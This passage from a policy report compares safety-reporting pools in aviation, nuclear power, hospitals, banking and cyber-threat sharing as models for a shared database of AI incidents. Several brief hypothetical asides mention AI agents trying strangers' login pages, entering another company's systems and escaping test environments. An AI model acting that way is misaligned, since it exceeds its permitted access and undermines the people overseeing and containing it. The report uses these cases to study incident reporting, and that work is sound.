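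The FAA encourages reporting with two separate protections, which FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. First, the agency may not use a report filed with NASA, or anything derived from it, in enforcement against the people involved. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, such as from radar, it may still record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate. To qualify for this waiver, the person must show that:

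- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person sent the report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The protection for reports has exceptions too. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, without removing the names. The database therefore consists mostly of near misses and small violations. If a custodian of AI incident reports copied these rules, it could accept a report of an agent that tried a stranger's login page and failed, but might have to send a report of a damaging break-in to the authorities.

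The waiver also affects which events people report. It is most useful to a pilot who thinks the FAA may already know about the mistake. A pilot whose error nobody else saw gains no legal advantage from reporting it, so the only reason to report is to help others.

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, whose figures run to the end of 2023. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They sort the reports, group those that describe the same event and pick out urgent hazards. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify a selected report. NASA then returns the strip with the reporter's name, date-stamped as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. It removes other identifying details and eventually destroys the original report.

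After that, NASA no longer has a name it could leak, which protects the reporter better than a promise of secrecy. The FAA states that NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality. The drawback is that analysts can't ask the reporter any questions they think of later. Hooey adds that removing the right details takes operational expertise, because the analyst has to protect the reporter and any third parties without deleting the facts that explain the hazard.

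When a report points to a hazard, NASA alerts whoever has the authority to fix it, such as an airport, a chart publisher or a manufacturer. In one case Hooey describes, a pilot reported that the wings of an aircraft with aftermarket winglets had oscillated in light turbulence. The FAA looked into it, found about 40 similar incidents and began a review. An airline with only one such event in its files would have had little reason to suspect the winglets.

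NASA can't order the recipients of its alerts to act. Connell counts 2,212 alerts and 939 responses between 2006 and 2015. In 21% of the responses the recipient had taken action because of the alert, and in another 11% it had started to. Together these make about 300 responses, so at most 14% of the alerts led to action that NASA heard about. Some recipients may have fixed the problem without replying. Of those who replied, 22% disputed the facts. Recipients were more responsive in the first quarter of operation, when Billings recorded 108 responses to 130 alerts and action under way on 70 of them.

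NASA also publishes some de-identified reports in a searchable database and excerpts in a monthly newsletter. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter the database. NASA keeps a basic classification of the rest.

### Intake, staff and what the counts mean

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In 2023 it received 106,087, an average of 8,841 a month. NASA says the system now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, though NASA's own total for February 2026 was lower. NASA puts the total since 1976 at over 2.3 million.

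The staff has probably not grown in step with the number of reports. NASA's recent accounts give neither a budget nor a headcount. An old InvestigateWest article put the team at about ten part-time experts and quoted Connell, then the director, as saying that funding had been flat since 1997. In an interview with Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*, she again described funding as flat and said that at some point NASA lacked the money to select more reports for public use. In 2023 about 408 reports arrived each working day. If two analysts read each report, each member of a ten-person full-time team would have to read about 80 a day. A custodian of AI incidents would receive far fewer reports, but its analysts might need days to work through the transcripts behind a single one.

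Growth in reports does not necessarily mean growth in danger, because nobody knows what fraction of events people report, or whether that fraction stays the same from year to year. Intake fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, which Hooey attributes to the reduction in flying during the pandemic. Intake can also rise because people feel safer about reporting. Neither change gives an incident rate, and estimates of unreported AI incidents have the same problem. Billings thought the value of the reports lay in careful study of the narratives rather than in counting events.

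### Reporting inside the airline

Since the 1970s, airlines have developed much more formal programmes than United's early one. An Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) is based on a written agreement between an airline, the FAA and usually a union. An employee reports a mistake to the airline's programme manager, who passes the report to a committee with a member from each party. The committee decides whether to accept the report and recommends any corrective action.

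According to the Flight Safety Foundation, when a report is accepted, the FAA promises not to use it for legal enforcement and the company promises not to use it for discipline. Airline pilots have historically worried more about the FAA, and flight attendants more about the company. The FAA's waiver for staff who report to NASA's central database doesn't stop an employer from disciplining them, so the company programme gives many staff protection that the database can't. The committee can also question the employee and change the airline's training, whereas NASA takes no part in corrective action. Connell counted 254 of these company programmes at 110 airlines and other operators in 2016, including 104 for pilots and 70 for maintenance staff.

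On their own, these programmes would resemble the situation before the TWA crash, with each airline learning from its own crews. In 2009 government auditors criticised the FAA for having no central database for analysing trends across them, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. The auditors also found confusion about which events the programmes excluded, and some employees thought the programmes offered a general amnesty. A machine-written summary of the article adds that American and Delta had earlier withdrawn over concerns that pilots would be punished. That is weak evidence, but it fits the general pattern that people stop reporting when they doubt they will be protected.

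NASA's database now receives many of the reports. The FAA's rules allow an organisation to transfer copies directly from its internal system to NASA, and Connell notes that most ASAP reports reach NASA by secure electronic transmission, which works with many kinds of airline software. The employee therefore writes only one account. The copy presumably also counts towards the waiver if it reaches NASA within 10 days, which gives staff a reason to welcome the transfer. Connell describes NASA's collection of these reports as the largest in any central location.

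The airline programmes' exact share of NASA's total intake is uncertain. Much better figures exist for air traffic controllers, whose programme started later.

### What happened when controllers got their own programme

For most of the system's history, NASA ran the only independent American programme that took reports directly from controllers. The FAA then set up the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which gave controllers their own confidential, non-punitive channel to local review committees. A neutral contractor processes each report and sends it to both the committees and NASA, which began handling the copies in November 2009.

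NASA received far more reports from controllers after ATSAP began, even though direct reports almost stopped. Rosenkrans reports that direct reports fell 97%, from a peak of 1,689 in 2006 to a low of 56 in 2011. But NASA also received 8,474 copies from ATSAP in 2010 and 7,826 in 2011. With the copies included, controllers' reports in 2011 came to 7,882, about 4.7 times the 2006 peak.

This is the clearest evidence in aviation on displacement. The new channel replaced direct filing, but the pool gained far more than it lost because the contractor routinely sent NASA a copy of every report. If the contractor had sent reports only to the local committees, NASA would have been left with 56. ASRS officials told Rosenkrans that the reports had also become more candid and detailed, although this was their impression rather than a measurement.

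The copying probably did not cause the increase in reporting. ATSAP came with a labour agreement and new protections, which more likely explain why controllers filed more reports. Under the FAA's current rules, the penalty waiver for reports to NASA does not apply to controllers covered by ATSAP, so they have little to gain from filing directly with NASA. People seem to send their first report wherever it gives them legal protection, and others can learn from it only if it is forwarded.

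A few controllers still wrote to NASA directly. Connell could not tell whether they were unaware of ATSAP or did not want to raise a particular matter through it. Either way, the central database gave them an alternative to a local committee they might not trust.

The gain has also shrunk since 2011. Hooey's figures imply about 2,900 controller reports in 2020, when traffic was low, and the 266 in February 2026 would amount to roughly 3,200 over a year. That rate is still nearly twice the old record for direct reports, but well under half the 2011 total. Controllers may be reporting less, forwarding may have become less complete, or NASA may have changed how it counts. An AI custodian that relied on forwarded copies would need to check regularly that they were still arriving.

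### Pooled flight data and the audits of it

In 2007 the FAA began a second pool, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS). It combines public records with two confidential sources, ASAP reports and aircraft recorder data. The recorder data fills some of the gaps in voluntary reports, because the aircraft logs a steep descent even if the pilot doesn't report it.

The MITRE Corporation, which runs a research centre for the FAA, holds the database. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2013) describes the rules. Airlines remove the names of crews and companies before they submit data. Each participant signs an agreement with MITRE on how it may store, use and release the data. A board that includes the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labour organisations approves every analysis and sends the findings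 to joint industry and government safety teams. In one study, analysts examined unnecessary terrain warnings in Northern California, then used the results to find other places in the country where pilots were getting many such alerts.

Membership grew from 11 airlines in 2007 to 44 in 2013, and the pool covered 95% of flights by the larger, mainly scheduled carriers. But a flight counted as covered if its airline contributed any of the confidential data. Recorder data covered only 41% of flights, and the pool held none for some aircraft types that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. One airline told the auditors that it captured only about 60% to 75% of its recorder data each month because it lacked the maintenance staff to download the rest. FAA and MITRE could ask airlines to do better but could not repair the data themselves. High membership can hide large gaps in what members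 contribute, as in the worked example where each developer files a single report.

Airlines sorted similar events into different categories in their ASAP reports, which often gave an event's location only in the narrative. MITRE dealt with this by translating the reports into a common classification. It also treated voluntary reports as signs of possible risk, to be checked against other data.

FAA inspectors could not use the confidential data to oversee individual airlines. The FAA maintained that airlines had never supplied it for surveillance. In the auditors' survey of inspectors and analysts, 74% of those who knew about the system thought national trends would improve their oversight, because they could learn of a problem at other airlines and look for it at the ones they oversaw. The FAA had told the auditors that it would widen access to trends in 2010, then moved the date to December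 2015. A follow-up by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still lacked national trend information, even though the system by then held data from 41 airlines, which the FAA estimated accounted for 99% of air carrier operations.

Keeping an inspector away from one airline's confidential reports clearly protects reporting. The case for withholding national trends is weaker, since a trend across 41 airlines need not expose any of them. The FAA seems to have protected its contributors' trust so carefully that it left some of the value of the pooled data unused. The 2021 audit also found no robust process for prioritising requests for analysis, and the FAA did not expect to complete the system's predictive features until 2025.

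### Airlines, pilots and AI developers

The proposal for SAFE, an exchange for AI developers, cites the NASA system as its model. The comparison is imperfect because NASA's reporters are mostly individuals. A pilot who reports an error protects their licence and livelihood, and loses no customers to the pilots who read about it. Waiving a regulator's fine would not protect an AI developer from lawsuits or competitors.

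The company programmes are a closer parallel for engineers at AI developers, who hold no federal licence and have more to fear from their employer. If a developer promised not to punish honest reports, its engineers could report more incidents internally, but the developer would still have to decide whether to share them outside the company.

ASIAS is more relevant to that second decision, since its members are competing companies. It shows that dozens of rivals will pool sensitive records if a trusted custodian holds them and the members help to control their use. But airlines fly similar aircraft into the same airports, so they have obvious reasons to want each other's reports. They are also numerous enough for de-identification to work, since a report without a name could have come from many of the 44 members. If only six AI developers shared a database, a description of the agent and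 its test environment might be enough for the other five to guess who filed the report.

The FAA already licensed pilots and could fine them or suspend their certificates, so a promise not to penalise them also gave them a reason to report incidents. A government cannot make a comparable promise to AI developers where the law sets no penalty for an AI incident.

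## Nuclear power, hospitals and banks: when local knowledge reaches the pool

In aviation, company reports reach the central database because somebody set up the transfer and keeps it running. Nuclear operators, hospitals and banks also started with knowledge scattered among separate organisations, but their pools have turned out very differently. It is useful to compare who holds the first report, what moves it to the pool, what an organisation loses by not contributing, and who pays.

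### The stuck valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of water that carries heat away from its reactor system. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it but stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping. Steam forming elsewhere pushed water up into the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water, so the level there rose even as the reactor lost water. The operators mistook the rising level for a sign of too much water and interfered with the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they closed a second valve and stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

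On 28 March 1979, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began in almost the same way. Derivan, who had been the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, recounts it in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Babcock & Wilcox made both reactors, and the same rising level misled the Pennsylvania operators. But their reactor was running near full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

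President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that both Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had investigated the Davis-Besse event. Neither had told other operators what to do if it happened to them. More than a year before the accident, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had warned in an internal memo that the same sequence at full power could damage the core. NRC staff had also raised the risk that operators would misread the pressurizer level, but this led to no action.

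Davis-Besse's experience had therefore reached the supplier of every reactor of that design and the regulator of every plant in the country, the two organisations best placed to spread it. The case shows that a recipient may fail to pass on a report even when it has the contacts to do so and understands the danger. It does not show that direct channels took reports away from a shared database, because the industry had no effective one.

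The Kemeny Commission concluded that the companies involved had failed to gather enough safety information, to analyse it, or to act on it. A database that simply stored reports would have addressed only the first failure. Someone also had to notice that one minor event at low power mattered to other plants.

### How INPO gets its reports

After the accident, the NRC planned a single programme for collecting operating experience and feeding it back to plants. The programme, described in the NRC's *Task I.E*, included operators, manufacturers and the NRC itself, and drew on foreign experience. Plants were expected to take corrective action. Meanwhile, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which in 1981 took over management of the industry's event-analysis programme, the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN).

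The NRC explained in Generic Letter 82-04 why one organisation should do the initial screening. American plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year, and each operator was supposed to make sure that somebody had checked all of them for lessons relevant to its own plant. If fifty operators each screened 4,000 reports, to take round numbers, they would do 200,000 readings a year. A central team would do only 4,000 and could send each operator just the events that matter to it. This saving is separate from the saving from needing fewer connections between members, and it grows with the number of reports.

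SEE-IN also had an easier start than most pools because plants already had to report many events to the NRC. INPO's analysts could use those reports for the industry's pool without asking anyone to write new ones. An AI custodian could be in a similar position if a government required developers to report incidents and then shared the reports with it. However, the NRC published most of its event reports, and an AI regulator might not.

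INPO also visits plants to see how well they operate, which lets it check whether a plant has acted on earlier warnings. NASA can't do this with its alerts to airlines and airports. *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, from Congress's auditor, GAO, describes INPO performance objectives above the minimum that NRC regulations require. *Timeline of Safety Enhancements to U.S. Nuclear Energy Plants*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, adds that INPO accredits training programmes.

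INPO has no power to close a plant, so much of its influence comes from other operators. It shares its ratings with the industry's chief executives, who have known since Three Mile Island that an accident at one operator's plant could bring new regulation and public opposition for all of them. The industry's mutual insurer adds financial pressure by requiring its members to belong to INPO and considering INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. An operator that left INPO would risk its insurance and its reputation.

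American nuclear operators have another advantage over AI developers. Many sell electricity in separate regions, often at prices a state regulator sets, so they seldom lose customers by helping another plant, whereas an AI developer might lose customers by helping a competitor.

### Hospitals and the two steps to a national network

American hospitals have stronger legal protection for incident reporting than nuclear operators do, yet their national database receives reports from few sources. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 set up a voluntary two-step system. A hospital first sends a report to a Patient Safety Organization (PSO), a private body that analyses safety events for its members. The PSO may then forward the report for inclusion in the national Network of Patient Safety Databases.

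The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, oversees both steps. According to AHRQ's *How Does the NPSD Work?*, a PSO submits its data to a privacy centre in a standard layout called the Common Formats. The centre removes identifying details before the data enter the national network. The network accepts reports of near misses and unsafe conditions as well as events that reached a patient.

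To encourage reporting, the Act protects material that a hospital prepares for a PSO and sends to it. Courts generally cannot order the hospital to hand it over, and a disciplinary body cannot use it against the hospital. The protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record. A PSO cannot be a health insurer, and it must have contracts with at least two providers.

The network was slow to produce anything. Government auditors reported in 2010 that AHRQ expected the network to be ready for hospital data by February 2011. The privacy centre could accept data in 2012, but in 2017 it still hadn't released any to the network, because removing identifying details had made the data less useful. AHRQ opened the public website in June 2019, fourteen years after the Act.

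### What the auditors found in 2019

The HHS inspector general's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) is the most detailed study of this system. The auditors surveyed 600 randomly selected general hospitals, of which 474 replied, and all 82 PSOs then listed, of which 74 replied.

The first step was working fairly well. About 59% of hospitals had a PSO. Of those, 97% found the relationship valuable, and 80% said the feedback and analysis they received had helped prevent further events. One hospital learned from its PSO that a medical device was malfunctioning. Among members, 87% said learning from the PSO's analysis was a very important reason for joining, and 83% said the same of legal protection. These are the hospitals' own opinions, and the auditors did not check whether patients had become safer.

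Far less information got through the second step. Of the 74 PSOs, 31 neither accepted reports in the Common Formats nor converted them, so they could not contribute to the network. AHRQ said that 18 PSOs had submitted data. The network held 1.8 million records at the time, and 87% of them came from the members of three PSOs.

A hospital that already gets useful advice from its PSO has little reason to care whether the PSO forwards its reports, and the PSO has little reason to forward them. In the survey, 42 of the 74 PSOs said it was unclear how submitting data would be valuable to them, and 44 said the same about their members. Hospitals and PSOs are in much the same position as developers A and B in the worked example, who copy reports to the pool only if copying takes little effort.

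### Does this show displacement?

The hospital system is the closest available test of whether protected one-to-one channels can leave a central database short of data. It clearly shows that such channels can exist alongside a database that receives too little data, but it's harder to show that they caused the shortage.

Without PSOs, the national network would probably have received less data. It takes its data from PSOs, and the same Act created both. Before the Act, hospitals had no comparable nationwide protection and were often reluctant to discuss their mistakes with outsiders. Many PSOs are also small pools themselves, since the typical one that works with hospitals has 47 of them as members. The hospital case most directly shows PSOs failing to forward reports to the network, rather than diverting reports that hospitals would otherwise have sent there.

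The evidence of competition is better at the first step. Among hospitals with no PSO, 97% said overlap with other safety work was an important factor in their decision not to join one, and about 80% mentioned overlap with federal or state reporting. Most of them were working with another organisation on patient safety. Wei and Heim argue that several reporting systems, each aimed at people who know different things, can give a fuller picture of incidents. Hospitals illustrate the drawback of having several systems that collect reports from the same staff about the same events. But some hospitals that didn't want to join may have given "redundancy" as a polite reason, and the survey doesn't show how many did.

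The data formats explain only part of the shortage at the second step. In 2019, 43 of the PSOs that replied could supply data in the required format, but only 18 PSOs had ever done so. A later audit, HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), found a wider gap. Of 44 PSOs working with hospitals, 23 used some version of the formats in 2023, but only three of the 44 had submitted data in 2022. If the formats had been the only obstacle, closer to 23 would have contributed.

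The formats also make the submitted data less useful. One hospital told the 2019 auditors that it had to classify as many as half of its events as "other", and one PSO put the figure as high as 80%. The formats were written for general hospitals and had no place for details that a rehabilitation hospital would want, such as whether a patient fell during physiotherapy. Reports of AI incidents could easily have the same problem. A form with boxes for "misuse" and "malfunction" might record that an agent left its test environment but not how it got out.

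PSOs also receive no federal money for their work, and those that collect data in another layout have to convert it or pay somebody to do so. Of the 74 PSOs in the earlier survey, 47 found the conversion difficult. In return they get reports mostly of high-level trends, which experts told the 2025 auditors were often too general to improve care. AHRQ publishes these results openly, so a PSO that contributes nothing can read them too. A contribution rule would prevent this free-riding, but withholding results of so little value might not persuade many PSOs to join.

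Hospitals also doubt that their reports will stay confidential. Some fear that HHS will punish them for events they share through the network, even though AHRQ and other HHS agencies cannot see identifiable reports at the privacy centre. AHRQ is a research agency and does not regulate hospitals, but another part of HHS runs Medicare, which pays hospitals and can penalise them. Even if the law clearly separates the two agencies, that may not reassure a hospital's lawyer.

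These explanations probably reinforce one another. A PSO could justify an expensive conversion if the results were valuable, and the results might be valuable if more PSOs sent detailed reports. None of the audits separates the effects, so nobody can say how much submissions would rise if AHRQ fixed only one of the problems.

### When one report has two purposes

Court cases on medical incident reports raise a difficulty for copying direct notices to a pool. An Illinois appeals court upheld protection for a pharmacy's incident reports in 2012, but the supreme courts of Kentucky and Florida held in 2014 and 2017 that the Act did not protect adverse-event reports that hospitals created to comply with state law. HHS stated in 2016 that information prepared for a purpose other than reporting to a PSO does not qualify for protection.

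If a hospital writes one account for the state and sends a copy to its PSO, a court may therefore be able to demand that account. Writing a separate analysis for the PSO is safer but takes more work. More than half of member hospitals in the 2019 survey found it challenging to work out what the law protects. According to one PSO, some hospitals in Florida had stopped reporting safety information because of the uncertainty.

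The same could happen to an AI developer. Suppose it writes an incident report for a company whose systems its agent entered, then sends a copy to a shared database under a promise of confidentiality. If the promise covers only documents written for the database, the copy may have no protection, and the easy copying that solved the problem in the worked example becomes legally risky. A safe harbour would need a rule for reports with two purposes. It could protect the copy and the custodian's analysis while leaving the original notice, and the facts in it, available to courts and regulators.

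Such protection can also go too far. Patient-safety advocates told the 2025 auditors that hospitals might report an event to a PSO mainly to keep it from patients and their families. HHS OIG treated this as an allegation and did not establish how often it happens. Protecting only the copy would make this kind of abuse harder.

Sometimes two recipients need different information. One patient safety organization said that its hospitals report patient falls to Medicare, which uses the data to adjust payments, but that it can't learn from those data how to prevent falls. Forwarding the Medicare reports to the organization would be easy but would hardly help it.

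Some PSOs reduce paperwork by holding "safe tables", confidential meetings at which staff from several hospitals discuss what went wrong. One PSO told HHS OIG that its membership had quadrupled since it introduced them. It said that hospitals hesitate to submit adverse events but "will talk in a protected environment". This fits the economic argument that conversation can produce knowledge that written filing would not. But the national network has little to collect unless somebody writes up the lessons afterwards.

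### The network in 2026

The network is still growing. AHRQ's *NPSD Dashboards* draw on more than 3.7 million records submitted through 2025, well above NASA's total for the past fifty years. But a large total can come from few contributors. No more than 13 PSOs submitted data in any year between 2010 and 2022.

When a database depends on a few contributors, the number of reports it receives can be unstable. AHRQ's *NPSD Chartbooks* count 481,300 reports submitted during 2021 and 59,565 during 2022, a fall of 88%. The 2025 audit gives 200,110 for 2022, perhaps because it counted by a different date or included other versions of the formats. Even by the audit's figure, submissions fell by more than half. As in aviation, the counts don't measure the rate of harm. AHRQ's *NPSD Chartbook 2023* (2023) warns that the data are not representative.

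Individual PSOs hold far more reports than the network receives from them. One, run by the non-profit ECRI and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, has gathered more than 8 million, according to ECRI (2026). Another, owned by Press Ganey, collected 870,733 in the year to November 2025, according to the company's *Safety in 2026*. Judging by its totals, the network gained roughly 360,000 a year from all PSOs combined between 2023 and 2025. The organisations may count events differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Pennsylvania, where state law requires hospitals to report, has collected more than 5.8 million reports in its own database.

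Much of the harm never enters any of these systems. The inspector general found in July 2025 that hospitals' own incident reporting and surveillance had missed 49% of the harm events in a sample of Medicare patients. Even if every hospital and PSO forwarded every event it recorded, the national network would still receive reports of only about half of such events. AI developers that rely on their own monitoring could miss incidents in the same way. In a survey of 124 people, mostly hospital quality and safety managers, ECRI found that 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 35% were unsure whether they had.

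AHRQ, the network's custodian, also has an uncertain future. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked* reports that it had 298 employees in fiscal 2024 and 103 in December 2025, and AJMC (2026) put the number at 74 by July 2026. Congress had given AHRQ $345 million for the year, but the agency had spent less than $15 million on grants. Roll Call's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies* (2026) reports that in July the agency ended many research projects before they were finished, including work on patient safety. HHS had announced that AHRQ would merge into a new Office of Strategy. The research association AcademyHealth testified to Congress that this office had no budget and no law authorising it.

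AHRQ still published a new edition of its statistics in 2026, so the cuts have not closed the network. They also came too late to explain why so few PSOs contributed in earlier years. But they show the risk of relying on a single government funder for a pool. In July 2026, volunteers at the Data Rescue Project made their own archive of the network's published data.

### Banks and their loss data

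Banks have pooled records of operational losses, a narrower kind of failure, for more than twenty years. These losses come from faulty processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as fraud. For example, an employee might send a payment to the wrong account, or a computer failure might force the bank to compensate customers. Most banks rarely suffer very large operational losses, so one bank's history is a poor guide to how bad its next large loss could be.

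A dozen banks founded the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association (ORX) in 2002 to deal with this problem. Members submit their losses above €20,000, classified by common standards. ORX checks the data, removes the names and returns the combined records to the members. A bank that wants the detailed data has to contribute its own. Members' fees pay for the work. Membership has grown to around a hundred banks and insurers.

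The threshold means members don't have to report every small error. It also gives them a fairly clear test of what they must submit, because losses appear in a bank's accounts. Auditors and bank supervisors already examine those accounts for other purposes, so a member that hid many losses would run some risk of being caught. AI developers keep no comparable ledger of unauthorised actions by their agents, so a contribution rule would be harder to enforce unless an outsider could inspect their logs.

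Regulation helped create the demand for shared loss data. The international capital rules called Basel II, published in 2004, allowed some banks to use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against operational losses, provided the models took account of losses at other banks. Banks could get some of this information from news reports, but the press mostly covers large losses, while a pool also contains ordinary ones. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the rules, agreed to replace the banks' own models with a standard formula. ORX has continued since then, which suggests that members also value the data for managing risk. It's also possible that they stay because the systems for submitting data already exist and cost little to maintain.

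ORX's standardised records suit their purpose better than the hospital network's do. A bank estimating the chance of a €50 million loss can learn a good deal from amounts, dates and categories without knowing exactly how each loss happened, but a hospital trying to prevent falls needs to know what led to each one. AI developers need both kinds of information, because they might use counts to estimate how often agents break out of test environments, but to prevent the next escape they would need to know what the agent did and which control failed.

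ORX gives its detailed data to members, so outside researchers can't easily check how completely members report or whether the exchange has reduced their losses. Its long life and large membership show only that banks find it worth paying for.

### Why two pools lasted and one stayed thin

| | Nuclear power: INPO | Hospitals: national network | Banks: ORX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the first report | The plant, and often the NRC | The hospital, then its PSO | The bank |
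| What moves it to the pool | Central staff screen reports that plants already file | The PSO may convert and forward it | Members must submit losses above the threshold |
| What an organisation loses by staying out | Standing with its peers, and possibly its insurance | Almost nothing, since the results are public | The detailed pooled data |
| Who pays | Operators | PSOs pay to submit; the government runs the network | Members |

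In the nuclear and banking pools, the organisations that supply the information also use the results and pay the custodian, so they will notice if the results become useless. In the hospital system, a PSO pays to forward a report and the hospital takes on any legal risk, while the benefit is spread among thousands of other hospitals. AHRQ can't require a PSO to submit anything. Protection under the Act applies as soon as a hospital reports to its PSO, so forwarding the report gives neither of them any further protection.

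An evaluator that tests agents for several AI developers could end up like a patient safety organization (PSO). It might receive candid reports and advise its clients well but have no reason to prepare a version of them for anyone else. A contract could require the evaluator to send each report to a shared database, as a contractor does with air traffic controllers' reports, and require the developers to pay for the work.

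Three cases are too few to establish that payment, peer pressure or a contribution rule made the difference, especially as the cases differ in many other ways. The hospital survey drew on 3,400 general hospitals, while INPO and ORX deal with far fewer organisations, which can watch one another more easily. Nuclear operators had just seen an accident that threatened their whole industry, and banks can express their failures in euros. The comparison also leaves out pools that closed and left little trace, some of which may have had strict contribution rules and paying members.

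In 2019 the inspector general recommended that the network accept data in other formats. If AHRQ had agreed, the change in submissions would have suggested how much of an obstacle the formats were. AHRQ did not accept the recommendation, and six years later the auditors were still listing the formats, the cost and the mistrust together as explanations.

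## Measurements of cyber-threat sharing

The hospital audits relied heavily on hospitals' and PSOs' own accounts of their reporting. Cybersecurity offers better data, because security firms log huge numbers of attacks and researchers can often see who knew about an attack and how long it lasted. A few studies have used these records to estimate the benefits of sharing or the harm caused by refusing to share.

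### Phishing sites that only a rival had found

A phishing site imitates a bank's website to collect customers' passwords. Many banks hire a take-down company to find these sites and persuade the hosting company or domain registrar to remove them. In 2008 these take-down companies sold their lists of phishing sites but would not share them with each other, so one company could know about a fake bank site and do nothing because a rival held that bank's contract.

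For *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2008) collected six months of lists of phishing sites from several sources, including two take-down companies that shared their lists with the researchers but not with each other. The researchers monitored every site until it disappeared, so they could measure how long a site lasted when the company responsible for removing it did not know about it. *The Phish Market Protocol*, by Moran and Moore, reports the study's main result: up to 40% of the sites imitating a company's clients appeared on other lists but never on its own, and the company found another 29% only after somebody else had.

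In *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a summary of their work on Light Blue Touchpaper, Moore and Clayton estimate that a phishing site stayed up about five days longer if the company responsible for removing it never learned of it, and two days longer if the company learned late. Using what they call a "rough and ready" model, they estimate that this put an extra $326 million a year at risk. Clayton (2008) breaks down the six-month totals by company in *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"*.

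| Over six months | A's client banks | B's client banks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total time phishing sites were online | 1,005,000 hours | 78,000 hours |
| Estimated time if the companies shared | 418,000 hours | 61,000 hours |
| Time due to not sharing | 587,000 hours | 17,000 hours |
| Money at risk as a result | $163 million | $3.5 million |

About 98% of the money at risk belonged to A's clients and their customers. B would have given away a great deal for little in return, so its refusal is understandable. Clayton suggests that B may have had a better list, or one that happened to match the researchers' other sources. A also had larger clients, and companies missed a larger share of sites for larger banks.

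The estimate assumes that sites the company missed would have come down as fast as the others if it had known about them. That is doubtful, because an obscure site may also attract fewer complaints from the public. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) gives figures for A's clients in the last three months of 2007 that allow a rough check. Sites that A never found lasted 112 hours on average. Sites that only A found lasted 51 hours, and those on both A's list and another lasted less than 40. So even when A knew about a site, it lasted longer if others had missed it. If the 112 hours are compared with the 51, A's not knowing about a site still added about two and a half days to its lifetime.

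In a comment on the authors' summary, an executive at the security company Cyveillance objected that forcing the best companies to give away data they had spent heavily to collect would drive them out of the business. This is close to the free-riding problem in Gordon and colleagues' model. Cyveillance had an obvious interest, but the study measures only what companies lost by not sharing the lists they already had, not how much they would have spent on finding new sites if they had been obliged to share.

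Moore and Clayton pointed to the anti-virus industry, whose members had exchanged samples of suspect code since the early 1990s. They thought the banks could force the take-down companies to change because the banks were paying them. Clayton also proposed that the companies form a "club" to keep newcomers from free-riding, much like a contribution rule.

Moran and Moore designed a paid exchange between pairs of companies. The buyer learns only about sites that imitate its own clients, and pays only for those it didn't already know. Cryptography hides from the seller which sites the buyer took, so the buyer reveals neither its client list nor the gaps in its coverage. In a test on two companies' real lists from April 2009, the procedure delayed each report by about five seconds. The test showed that the method works technically, but it didn't show whether two rivals would agree on a price.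 If they did, the channel would not divert reports from a shared database, because these companies had refused to share their lists with competitors at all.

### The loss of one large contributor

Since 2016, federal agencies and companies have been able to exchange indicators through the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a shared pool operated by CISA. An indicator is a short technical clue to an attack that a computer can check automatically, such as a malicious internet address or the fingerprint of a harmful file.

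The service seemed to be growing at first. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of federal participants rose by more than 15% and the number of non-federal participants by 13% over 2019 and 2020 (DHS OIG, 2022). But CISA had made only limited progress in improving the quality of the information. According to an audit published in September 2020, this was partly because few participants shared any indicators with CISA, technical standards were late, and there were too few staff.

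The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* quotes the inspector general's 2024 audit, which found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of indicators fell by 93%. According to the audit, participation fell partly because CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that supplied data, and indicators fell largely because a single "key Federal agency" stopped sharing.

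Between 2020 and 2022, the number of participants fell by 56% and the number of indicators fell by 93%. If all participants had contributed equally, the number of indicators would also have fallen by 56%. Like the hospital network, the service had depended heavily on very few contributors.

The agency left because of unspecified security concerns about moving information from its existing system into AIS, according to the audit as quoted by The Washington Times (2024). The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, notes that CISA upgraded AIS to a new version in March 2022, which may have contributed. None of this suggests that the agency left because it preferred private channels. It may have continued to warn selected partners directly, but that would be a result of its leaving, not the cause. The 93% also measures volume, so if many of the lost indicators were duplicates or out of date,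 participants lost much less protection than the drop in volume would suggest.

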